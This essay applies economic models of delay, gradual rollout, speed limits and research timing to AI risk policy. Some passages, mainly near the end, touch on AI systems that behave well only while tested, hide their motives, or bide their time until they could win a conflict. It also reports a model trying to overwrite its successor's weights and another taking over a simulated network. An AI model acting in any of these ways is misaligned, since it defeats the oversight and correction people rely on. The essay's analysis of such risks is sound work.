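- The information will come. Some uncertainty never goes away, and Pindyck saw little evidence that time would settle the social costs of global warming, acid rain or species extinction. With AI, developers may also keep test results to themselves.
- It will come in time, which means before the point of no return.
- It would change the decision. If a study could move the probability of harm from 0.2 only to 0.15 or 0.3, the precaution would be worth buying either way, because both figures are well above 0.1. The study would be worth nothing for this decision, however interesting its results were.
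- People will act on it. A company whose revenue depends on a model may dispute a warning that it would have accepted before the launch.

Someone who proposes to wait should be able to say what they expect to learn, by when, and what they would then do differently. Someone who says only "We need more evidence" may well be right, but they haven't specified any of these things.

### Paying to keep late action possible

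People can also wait while paying for measures that make late action more effective. At q = 0.6, waiting and acting now both cost 10. A measure that raises q to 0.7 lowers the cost of waiting to 8, so it is worth up to 2. If the measure costs 1, the total is 9, which is less than either original choice.

Keeping a hospital's old procedures in working order and restricting access to a powerful model are both measures of this kind. Testing and monitoring can instead improve the chance of a timely warning. At q = 0.9, raising that chance from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts the expected loss from waiting from 10.4 to 7.2. Without the improvement, the better choice would be to act now, with an expected loss of 10, so the improvement is worth 2.8.

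Such measures are not always worthwhile. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts the cost of waiting from 16 to 14, but acting now still costs only 10, so the measure gains nothing. A small improvement in emergency planning may be useless against a danger that will be almost impossible to stop once visible.

People can also take part of a precaution early. Pindyck considered a policy in which each additional ton of emissions costs more to eliminate. When the first ton cost $4,000, waiting was worth $68 million more than acting immediately, but when it cost $1,000, acting immediately was worth $76 million more. In his 1998 paper, governments could cut emissions gradually, and greater uncertainty led to a smaller first cut. Applied to AI, this suggests taking cheap precautions early and leaving expensive ones until more is known, provided that the expensive ones will still work by then.

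### Whether the probabilities are too uncertain

This arithmetic starts from a probability of 0.2, but nobody has the data to estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe accurately. Collingridge would add that people can't even list the possible outcomes. The formula could then make a guess look precise.

Often, though, people need to know only whether the probability is above or below a threshold. If late action would prevent just a fifth of the harm, acting now is better at any probability above 0.11. Two people who put the probability at 0.15 and 0.6 disagree strongly about AI, but both should act now. If late action would reliably prevent nine-tenths of the harm, estimates of 0.15 and 0.4 both favour waiting. The uncertainty matters in the middle of the table, where people can use the arithmetic to identify their disagreement but not to settle it.

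In the example, the expected loss from waiting is proportional to the probability, so someone who finds 0.05 and 0.35 equally credible can average them and use 0.2. Their doubt about the right figure matters only if they can resolve some of it before they decide.

*Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a planner who does not know whether the cost of pollution tends to rise or fall. The planner watches the actual costs, updates the probability that the trend is upwards, and acts once this probability passes a threshold that rises with time. Larger random swings in the costs delay action on average, but a steeper unknown trend brings it forward, even though a steeper trend also makes the future more uncertain. More uncertainty is therefore not always a reason to wait. But the model does not answer Collingridge, because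 the planner starts with only two possible trends and a probability for each.

If the harm is 10,000 instead of 100, waiting is better only if late action can prevent more than 99.6% of it. Someone who values human survival highly enough can therefore justify almost any precaution, and an opponent can use the same reasoning to reject it by arguing that the precaution might lead to permanent tyranny. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, lists damage that grows out of proportion to its cause, irreversibility and long time horizons among the complications of deciding under uncertainty. AI catastrophes would probably involve all three. For losses this large, the formula is more useful for showing which assumptions drive a conclusion than for deciding how much to spend.

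If the objection is right, it weakens the case for waiting as well as the case for acting. Nobody can then be confident that a warning will arrive or that late action will work. But the example has so far assumed that early action prevents all of the harm, and people who don't understand a danger may choose the wrong precaution. If an early precaution has only a 0.7 chance of working, and people who choose it cannot try again, acting now means spending 10 and still expecting 6 of harm. Waiting is then better whenever q exceeds 0.3, if the warning is certain to arrive in time. This kind of ignorance most weakens the case for expensive precautions aimed at one danger. It matters less for measures that would help people respond to many dangers, such as the ability to withdraw a model quickly.

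## Learning by waiting and learning by use

Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime, so the source of the information matters. Learning by waiting means finding things out as time passes, for example while researchers test a model in a laboratory. Learning by use means finding things out by developing or deploying the technology further. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, favours learning by use. He said in a 2025 interview that the risks are real and that the only way to address them properly is "to ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

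Economists have modelled both kinds of learning and come to opposite conclusions about how fast to proceed. These results are theoretical and follow from the economists' assumptions. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates of how dangerous AI is or how fast anyone learns about it.

### When time brings the information

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors, all using an old technology. Each sector can switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses. They call the discovery of these uses a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and they continue to suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology is.

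At the start, nobody knows whether a disaster will come. Each year without one makes people a little more confident that the technology is safe, and they learn at the same rate whether every sector has adopted it or none has.

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds its expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that a disaster comes soon, times the chance that the sector would be stuck, times the loss from being stuck. Sectors with little to lose should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

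In their illustration, the chance of a disaster is 20% at the start, and if one is coming it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched would be stuck, with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and people discount the future at 4%. Their formula then gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

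| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Share using it if it improves 2.6% a year | Share using it if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

After the first few decades, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, even though it is more useful. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology, so being stuck with the faster-growing one does more harm. At a 4% discount rate, damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year forever has a present value of about 71, compared with 500 if it grows by 3.8% a year. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

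The size of this effect depends heavily on the growth rate being just below the discount rate. Its direction depends on the damage being large and growing with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage constant in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster improvement calls for faster adoption. Growing damage seems a reasonable assumption for hacking, where a more capable model can break into more systems. It seems to fit less well for pupils who stop learning to write because a chatbot does their essays, since a better chatbot may not make this much worse.

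Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. They may even adopt it in the wrong order. For example, mass-produced disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to adopt.

They defend the assumption that learning does not depend on adoption. They say that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but that if early adoption does help people learn, there may be a case for experimenting in a few sectors.

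### When only use brings it

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024; final version in *Economic Policy*, 2025) changed that one assumption. In its model, a planner chooses how widely people adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of adoption, so a tenth of full adoption gives a 10% chance and full adoption makes discovery certain.

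Suppose, using invented figures, that adopting AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but also does harm of 3 per period if AI is harmful, which the planner thinks has a 40% chance of being true. Full adoption in the first period is worth 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a planner who ignored learning would reject it. But after full adoption, the planner will know by the second period whether AI is harmful and will continue only if it is safe. If later benefits count for 0.9 of present ones, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The total is 0.34, so the planner should adopt AI at once despite the expected loss in the first period.

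If a laboratory could find out the truth just as quickly, waiting would be better, because the planner would avoid the expected loss of 0.2 and still gain the 0.54. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about whether people have to use AI to learn about its harms.

Gans's case for speed also depends on adoption being reversible. If it is irreversible, a planner who adopts fully learns the truth too late to use it, and one who adopts nothing learns nothing. In his model, the value of learning is then proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share adopted in the first period, so learning is most valuable at half of full adoption. With the figures above, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 30% would adopt fully if learning were impossible, but should adopt only 59% if use brings information. One who puts it at 35% would adopt nothing without learning, but should adopt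 46% with it. Learning by use therefore moves both planners toward partial adoption, and their choices end up fairly close.

Gans mentions two ways to make learning by use safer. One is to invest in limiting the harm, for instance through better cybersecurity, although this also reduces the benefit of finding the harm early. The other is to fund several different AI designs, so that an alternative is available if the dominant one proves harmful. Collingridge similarly advised keeping technical options open.

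### A cap that rises with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), evidence about whether a technology is good or bad comes partly from scaling it up and partly from the passage of time. A firm chooses how far to scale up and can never scale back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing than society to take risks, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it gets an outsized share of the gains.

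The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator uses only its own evidence to work out how quickly it would scale up the technology itself, and sets that speed as the limit. The firm may go more slowly without paying anything. The regulator raises the limit as reassuring evidence arrives and leaves it unchanged after bad news.

They give no numerical example, so this one is invented, and it is simplified so that evidence arrives only between periods. Over three periods, a firm can release a system to 10,000, 40,000 or 100,000 users. The system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Each thousand users bring a benefit of 1 per period if it is safe and a harm of 15 if it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the chance that people discover this by the end of a period is 20% with no users, 50% with 10,000 and 80% with 40,000. Once they do, the firm stops expanding, but it can't take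 the system back from those who have it.

| Users if no danger appears (thousands) | Expected value to society |
|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | −180 |
| 0, 0, 100 | −6 |
| 40, 100, 100 | 0 |
| 10, 100, 100 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 100 | 21 |
| 10, 40, 100 | 36 |

The best plan is to expand use from 10 to 40 to 100 over three periods. If the system is safe, the total benefit is 10 + 40 + 100 = 150. If it is dangerous, the average harm is 990, most of it to early users who are stuck with the system. The expected value is 0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 990 = 36. The chance of danger falls from 10% to about 5% after a quiet first period and to about 1% after a quiet second one. Waiting two periods and then releasing the system to everyone is worse than never releasing it, because too little evidence arrives while nobody uses it.

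If laboratory tests caught 80% of dangerous systems in each period, no matter how few people used them, the best plan would be to wait one period and then release the system to all 100 thousand people. That plan is worth 120. Gradual release is therefore useful as a way of learning only to the extent that laboratory tests miss the danger.

Suppose the firm gets all of the benefit but bears only a third of the harm. Without a speed limit, it would start with 40 thousand users and go to 100 thousand in the next period, and this rollout would be worth nothing to society. The speed limit would hold the firm to 10 thousand users in the first period, 40 thousand in the second and 100 thousand in the third.

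In their first theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this kind of cap gives society the best worst-case guarantee. A rule's worst case is its lowest expected value to society, across everything the firm might learn and every degree of risk-taking that the model allows. The cap makes this value as high as possible, which is 36 in the example. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself. The cap's expected value is never lower than this, because the firm can depart from the path only by going more slowly. Since the firm is keener to expand than society is, whatever persuades it to slow down is on average a good enough reason for society too.

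The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its rule. Other rules can give the same guarantee, for example by adding payments that depend on how far the firm scales up. But at some point the regulator would have reason to replace such a rule with another that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the guarantee without ever giving the regulator such a reason to replace it, so it doesn't depend on promises or threats that the regulator would later prefer to drop.

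The theorem guarantees only that society does as well on average as the regulator could have done with its own evidence, so the firm may still expand when this harms society. In the last period of the example, expanding harms society if the chance of danger is above about 6%, but it benefits the firm until the chance reaches about 17%. If the firm privately learns that the chance is 12%, it will expand to 100 thousand users, and the regulator, who still thinks the chance is 1%, will let it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

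### Limited trials

Guerreiro and colleagues model a simpler version of gradual release. A developer first gives an AI system to a limited group of users, and then someone decides whether to release it widely or withdraw it. A larger trial is more likely to produce information, but each extra user raises that chance by less than the one before. For example, if the chance rises with the square root of the number of users and reaches 100% at a million, it is 10% with 10,000 users and 50% with 250,000.

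They cite Project Glasswing as a case of a developer limiting a release to learn about risks. Anthropic's restriction shows that a company will sometimes hold a model back, but it was also meant to give software firms time to repair flaws, so it is less clear that learning was the reason.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) describes a similar choice for a company deciding whether to use AI in its own business. The company can install a system now, run a limited trial, or wait. Installing it brings income at once but may tie the company to a model that soon becomes outdated. Waiting keeps the company's options open, but its staff learn nothing. A trial costs less than a full installation, and the staff learn skills, such as preparing data and checking the output, that will still be useful when better models arrive.

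In one of Tewari's illustrations, the best available AI is expected to become 80% more useful by the next period, and a system installed today would capture only a fifth of that improvement. A trial is then worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and installing now −0.098. If the company can design the system to capture four-fifths, installing now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice.

A trial beats waiting only if it adds more to the value of the later decision than it costs. In the illustration, it costs 0.12, and the company should be willing to pay up to about 0.22. A polished demonstration that leaves the staff with no lasting skill would not be worth even 0.12.

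Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, counts only the company's own profit, so his figures leave out harm to anyone else. The learning also differs, because his trial adds a known amount of skill, while a safety trial is meant to reveal whether the system is dangerous.

### Applying the models to AI

Some harms appear only when very many people use a system. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems innocuous at first but changes behaviour more broadly once it is deployed. A laboratory study or small trial can measure how one person responds to the algorithm, but not how people respond to one another's responses. Small trials can also miss rare harms. If a system seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case, while a trial with 300,000 users has a 95% chance. Even when a case occurs,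 someone has to recognise that the system caused it.

Other harms take time to appear, however many people use the system. Hospital staff, for example, don't forget their old procedures any faster when a thousand other hospitals buy the same software. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by letting an AI system's short-run effects differ from its long-run effects, so some uncertainty remains even after a successful trial. A fast rollout then brings in many more users before evidence of these harms appears.

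All of these models treat the danger as a fact that can be discovered by observation. This may not work for an AI that can recognise a test and behave well during it. Carlsmith worries that AIs may work against people's attempts to learn their motives. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, 20 quiet years reduce the chance of disaster from 20% to 8%. If half of the original risk came from systems that would show no sign of danger in that time, the same 20 years would reduce the chance only to about 15%. An adaptive cap would then rise too fast, because the regulator would take good behaviour for evidence of safety.

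A limited trial may not help much with a system that behaves well only until it could win a conflict. Learning by use also assumes that people survive the harm and can act on what they learn. In Gans's model, the planner loses 2 in the first period if AI is harmful and then stops using it, which would be impossible after extinction. His argument applies much better to job losses, misinformation and ordinary cybercrime, the harms he mainly had in mind.

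Developers usually learn more from use than regulators do, because they run the systems and see the records. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes a danger called weak optimism. Each month without a disaster makes a developer a little more confident, and it may become confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same belief would stop because it gives more weight to the harm. A tax on development may fail to prevent this, since the developer's growing confidence can be just enough to keep it willing to pay. A fixed upper limit on development prevents it, and the regulator can raise the limit as it learns.

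But the regulator can adjust the limit sensibly only if it learns how safe a system is. If developers keep their test results to themselves, as Bengio and colleagues say they sometimes do, the regulator may keep the limit too low for a safe system or raise it too far for a dangerous one. A regulator with its own testers could set the limit better.

The regulator also needs a level of use that it can measure and control. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, this could be the number of users, which the developer can reduce if something goes wrong. Once the developer has published the weights, nobody can limit that number, so any gradual rollout has to come before publication.

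## Whether safety research is worth more early or late

A regulator with its own testers needs good tests, which somebody has to develop first. The best time to do this research depends on its tractability, meaning how much of the problem an extra unit of effort solves, and on how tractability changes as the danger gets closer.

### Ord's five effects

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described five effects that make an hour's work worth more at some dates than at others. Existential risks threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One of these effects, nearsightedness, favours working later, and the other four favour working earlier.

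He uses "nearsightedness" to mean the difficulty of seeing a distant threat clearly. Suppose someone spends ten years on the safety of AIs that improve themselves. She may then find that another risk mattered more, that she chose the wrong part of AI safety, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. If she had waited, she could have chosen better.

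Course setting means finding out whether a whole effort is going in the wrong direction, and redirecting it if so. If 100 people are working on the wrong problem, correcting the mistake 30 years before the danger arrives redirects 3,000 person-years of work, compared with 300 if it is corrected three years before.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. People who make these gains sooner have longer to use them.

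Growth means using work now to get more work done later. Money invested at a few percent a year can buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Ord thought recruitment could do far better. One hour spent recruiting early could perhaps produce a hundred hours of later work, until most of the easily interested people have joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

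Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done in sequence. However many builders work on a skyscraper, they can't start the tenth floor before the ninth, and safety research may need a similar chain of discoveries. Ord was least certain about this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit of starting early compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

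Ord concluded that people should begin with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific dangers for later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. In making these guesses, he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He took that horizon from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers.

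Ord still wanted some early research on specific dangers, because it could show whether a risk was credible, give the subject academic standing and help with fundraising. He thought these benefits came through course setting and growth. One reader, commenting on a copy of the essay from the Global Priorities Project, gave more weight to the research itself. The reader argued that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do research, not just talk about it, and that researchers learn things from concrete work that they would not learn from planning it.

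### When the horizon is a few years

The survey's earlier date, 2040, is less than 14 years away, and MacAskill sees a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion before then. Ord's guesses don't apply unchanged to a shorter horizon, because the effects behind them take time to build up.

If his two figures were exactly right for a 30-year horizon and both effects built up at a steady rate, specific research would lose about 7% of its value for each year it came early, while growth work would gain about 8%. The table compares both with an hour of specific research done when people need it.

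| Years until people need the work | Specific research now | Growth work now | Growth work divided by research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 10 | 100 |
| 14 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

With 30 years left, growth work is a hundred times as valuable as specific research. With three years left, it is less than twice as valuable, assuming that recruits are useful at once. If they need two years of training first, only one year of growth remains, and the growth factor falls from 1.3 to about 1.1. The exact numbers assume steady rates, but the gap should narrow under almost any assumption.

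Self-improvement also loses value as the time left to use it shrinks. Suppose a researcher produces one unit of work a year, and a year of training would make her 50% more productive. Over 30 years, the training raises her output from 30 units to 43.5. Over three years she produces 3 units with or without it, and over two years she produces less if she takes it. Course setting remains useful, but a three-month review takes up 8% of a three-year programme, compared with less than 1% of a 30-year one.

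Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done in order, becomes more of a constraint as time runs short. If a project has five such steps of a year each, people with 30 years can wait 25 before starting, but people with five years have to start today. People with only three years can't finish it and should look for a less thorough solution with fewer steps.

Nearsightedness is now a weaker problem, but it remains. Researchers can study models that resemble the ones they worry about, but the design could still change within three years. One such change came when developers discovered that a model does better with more computing power while it answers. Ord also added a later argument by Owen Cotton-Barratt that some early research is a useful hedge, because if the danger comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem.

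### A few people keeping watch, or decades of work

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks most work on AI risk should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that people will know more about the problem later and that resources spent on it now have other uses. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that if AI develops as energy or transport did, many competing suppliers will improve it gradually and people will mostly deal with problems as they appear. For example, a taxi firm would soon notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to passengers. He added that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they worked, and that money invested now will pay for much more analysis later.

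He sees a stronger case for early work if a single AI could suddenly overpower everyone, because there would be few warnings. But he considers this unlikely. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, replied in Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019) with reasons that don't depend on a sudden takeover:

- Giving an AI human values may make it costly to design and run. If developers build the first human-level AIs without those values, safer AIs may never catch up.
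- AIs may take over the economy slowly by their own standards but too quickly for people to solve the problem first.
- Property rights may not protect people from AIs that are far more capable than they are.
- Superhuman AIs may find ways to change what people believe and value, for example through very effective propaganda.

In the discussion that followed, Hanson agreed that a few people should work on the problem now, so that they can tell everyone else when it is getting close. He objected to calls for much more than this, and pointed out that researchers in most fields want more money for their own. Dai answered that the safest approaches to alignment seem to require solving hard philosophical problems. These might take a century, so starting only after a clear 10-year warning would be "pretty hopeless".

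Much of the disagreement is about whether extra resources can make up for lost time. Hanson said that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". Another commenter replied that 50 Einsteins would not have invented general relativity 50 times as fast. A third guessed that a software project's output grows with the logarithm of the number of programmers, so going from 10 programmers to 1,000 would only triple the output. The same commenter thought independent teams might do much better if the solution needs just one breakthrough. If 20 teams each have a 5% chance of finding it in a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. That chance would be lower if the teams all made the same mistaken assumption.

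Dai also doubted that funders would gain much by saving their money, because they might struggle to hire qualified researchers once everyone else is trying to hire them too.

Hanson said in the exchange that AGI was not remotely close. He offered to bet against a forecast by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and 35% within 20. Neither date has arrived. But Hanson also said that people could do lots of useful work once they saw "the actual form of relevant systems", and researchers can now see much of that form. Testers have watched Claude Mythos take over a simulated corporate network, and one earlier model tried to overwrite its successor's weights. These incidents mean that research on present models is no longer premature by Hanson's own standard, though they don't show that he is wrong about gradual development.

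A short horizon creates a different difficulty for Dai, because if the philosophical problems really need a century, starting now will not solve them within ten years. They would then be a reason to slow AI down or to look for approaches that don't depend on solving them. In a comment on *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, Dai allowed a significant chance that people get lucky and the problems turn out not to be so hard, but he would not rely on it. He has since suggested that philosophers begin by making the problems clearer to AI researchers, decision makers and the public, which is much more feasible in a few years than trying to solve them directly.

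### Szilard and Asilomar

In 2015, Katja Grace examined two episodes in the history of science that have a reputation as successful early action against a new danger. She did this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to find out whether the episodes deserve that reputation and whether they hold lessons for AI.

The first concerns Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's findings, he correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before anyone built a nuclear weapon. AI Impacts adds that he offered the patent to the British War Office to keep secret, and that the War Office had accepted it by 1936. The patent neither hid the technology nor interested the military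 in it, and it isn't clear which of the two Szilard intended.

Szilard had more success persuading other physicists not to publish sensitive results. This secrecy largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and its publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. MIRI says that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind the United States for unrelated reasons. In 1939 he and Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt, who set up a committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

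Szilard had excellent foresight, but in 1934 he could do little with it. The secrecy campaign achieved more because by then there were specific results to withhold, but one physicist's refusal undid much of it.

The second case is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) traces it to a 1972 experiment at Stanford. Paul Berg and his colleagues had joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium, and planned to put the result into living bacteria. Berg stopped after another scientist objected. In 1974 a committee he chaired called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments, and everyone observed it. Attendees at the conference then ended the moratorium and agreed on safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health made these guidelines a condition of funding,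 and companies followed them voluntarily.

Grace looked for signs that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for dangers 15 or more years away, and found almost none. The scientists were worried about experiments they could already do. She also found no evidence of earlier research aimed at the problem. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, knew of nobody who had predicted the new methods. However, an earlier conference on tumour viruses and a growing literature on bioethics had made scientists more prepared to take the danger seriously.

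The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, and experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this. The conference improved general laboratory safety, which had suffered as people without training in handling microorganisms entered the field. It probably also did some harm, because worry about engineered organisms seems to have drawn attention away from natural ones, which may be more effective as weapons.

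In the Asilomar case, scientists responded within a few years to a danger that nobody had prepared for. This seems to support Hanson, but nobody knows whether the response would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria developed for safety were less feeble than researchers believed. Grace also imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the chance. The precautions would halve the problem if the organisms cause stomach aches, but would only delay disaster by about a month if a single escape destroys civilisation.

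Neither case tests early technical safety research, since Szilard tried secrecy and persuasion and the Asilomar scientists acted at short notice. The cases do suggest that a correct prediction is of limited use unless there is something practical to do about it, and that general improvements can be worthwhile even if the feared danger never appears. Ord (2022), writing about the atomic bomb, compares such history to another traveller's account of a nearby land, which can give valuable hints but is not a map.

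### Whether AI researchers will make present work obsolete

Ord thought that early research loses value partly because people may later build tools that make research easier. AI systems able to do safety research themselves would be an extreme case.

Suppose 20 researchers have three years, and in the third year AI makes each of them ten times as productive. They produce 20 units of research in each of the first two years and 200 in the third, so the first two years contribute only a sixth of the total. Even so, if the researchers stopped work until the third year, they would lose those 40 units.

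The example also assumes that people can rely on all 200 units. Suppose they have to check the results first and have time to check only 60. The team then ends up with 100 usable units, including 40 from the early work. If it instead spent the first two years developing better ways to check AI research, and doubled the amount it could check, it would end up with 120. If the new methods raised that amount only to 90, direct research would have been the better choice. The best early work may therefore be whatever removes the main limit on AI researchers later.

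Some results are much easier to check than others. If an AI doing safety research proposes a way to stop a model giving instructions for a known type of attack, people can try the attack and count how often it succeeds. A method for removing hidden motives is harder to check, because a good score may mean only that the model has learned to hide them better. Carlsmith's worry that AIs will work against attempts to learn their motives applies to AIs doing research too, since people might be asking an untrustworthy AI to design the test of whether it can be trusted. Several different AIs could check one another's work, but this helps less if they tend to fail in the same way.

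AI systems that do research could also speed up the development of more dangerous models. If development became ten times as fast, three years of progress would take less than four months. Safety experiments that run on computers might speed up as well, but legislators would not pass laws ten times as fast, and harms that take years to appear in hospitals or schools would still take years. Automated research could therefore increase the amount of safety work but leave less time for the slowest steps.

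### What can wait for better tools

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people cannot always leave the many problems that rapid AI progress might bring for future AI systems to solve. A problem can wait only if those systems will arrive and solve it early enough for people to use the solution before the point of no return. For example, if AI systems capable of the research are three years away, they need a year to find a solution, and companies and governments need two more years to adopt it, the problem can wait only if the point of no return is more than six years away.

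Nobody knows these dates exactly, so the size of the possible loss matters too. Suppose research now costs 10 and has a 50% chance of solving a problem. Better tools would solve it for 1, but they have a 20% chance of coming too late. The table shows the expected cost of relying on the tools alone and of doing the research now with the tools as a backup.

| Expected loss if nobody solves the problem | Rely on later tools | Research now, with later tools as a backup |
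|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| 200 | 40.8 | 30.4 |

People should wait to do the research if the smaller loss is at stake, but do it now if the larger loss is at stake, even though the research is as likely to fail as to succeed and the tools will probably arrive in time.

Protecting a model's weights can't wait for an AI that designs better security, because someone may steal the weights first. People also can't leave it to AIs that do research to decide who should control those AIs, because whoever controls them by then may already have gained too much power. But a fault that makes a model's answers slightly less useful can wait if developers will be able to correct it easily.

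It is harder to say whether work on Dai's philosophical problems is worth more early or late. The problems could wait if nobody makes an irreversible decision that depends on the answers before capable AIs can help. Someone who expects those AIs to be obedient assistants, with no philosophical views of their own to promote, has good reason to think the work can wait. Dai's worry about persuasion is a reason to start early, because people may not be able to tell a sound philosophical argument from one that is merely convincing.

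### Kinds of work by best date

| Kind of work | Best time to do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for signs of danger and deciding which problems matter | Before the capability exists, and regularly afterwards | It costs little and can redirect everything that follows |
| Training and recruiting researchers | Several years before people need them | New researchers take time to become useful |
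| Research with many dependent steps | Before the capability exists | Extra staff can't replace missing years |
| Securing weights | Before a model worth stealing exists | Nobody can recall stolen copies |
| Methods for checking AI research | Before AIs do most of the research | Checking may limit how much of it people can use |
| Tests and repairs for a particular type of model | When the model exists but is little used | Researchers can study the real system while few people depend on it |
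| Studies of effects on society | From first use into wide use | Some harms need many users or many years to appear |
| Research that is easy to check and not urgent | When AI tools can do it well | The same work will cost much less |

With a horizon of a few years, several of these dates coincide, so people have to divide the work among themselves. The reader who replied to Ord's essay thought that an outstanding AI researcher should probably do research and an outstanding campaigner should recruit. This seems right for a short horizon, because neither has much time to learn the other's job.

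## How neglect changes the value of early work

The value of one more researcher also depends on how much work other people will do on the same problem. A problem is neglected if it receives little total effort before people need the solution, and the number of people working on it today can be a poor predictor of that total.

Suppose 100 people work on each of two problems, and both groups grow by 10% a year. People need a solution to one problem within three years and to the other within 30. The urgent problem will have received 331 person-years of work by its deadline, and the distant one about 16,400. The two problems look equally neglected today, but the distant one will get about 50 times as much work before its deadline.

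### Logarithmic returns

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out what this means for AI safety, focusing on problems whose difficulty nobody knows even roughly. Suppose a solution might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 person-years, and the true figure is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range. Raising the total work from 100 to 1,000 person-years then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 also adds 25 points, but takes ten times as much extra work.

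The chance of success therefore grows with the logarithm of x, the total work done before the deadline, so an extra person-year adds an amount proportional to 1/x. It adds about 0.11 percentage points when the total is 100 person-years and about 0.001 when the total is 10,000.

This gives early arrival more weight than its probability alone would, because people will have done less work by then.

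### Two models

Cotton-Barratt compared two problems. S is the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI first arrives within 20 years (by 2035), and L is the same problem if it arrives 20 to 70 years away. His first model is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

- v is the expected value of an extra unit of work on the problem now.
- p is the probability that people will face the problem.
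- n is the relevance of work done now, which nearsightedness reduces.
- r is the total of relevant resources, past and future, that the problem receives before people need the solution.

The value of an extra unit of work is the probability that people face the problem multiplied by the probability that the unit solves it. With logarithmic returns, the second probability is proportional to n/r, so r is in the denominator of the formula for the unit's value.

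Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, to estimate the inputs. Multiplying their median estimates (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) gives about 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early arrival is about three times as valuable as extra work on later arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely.

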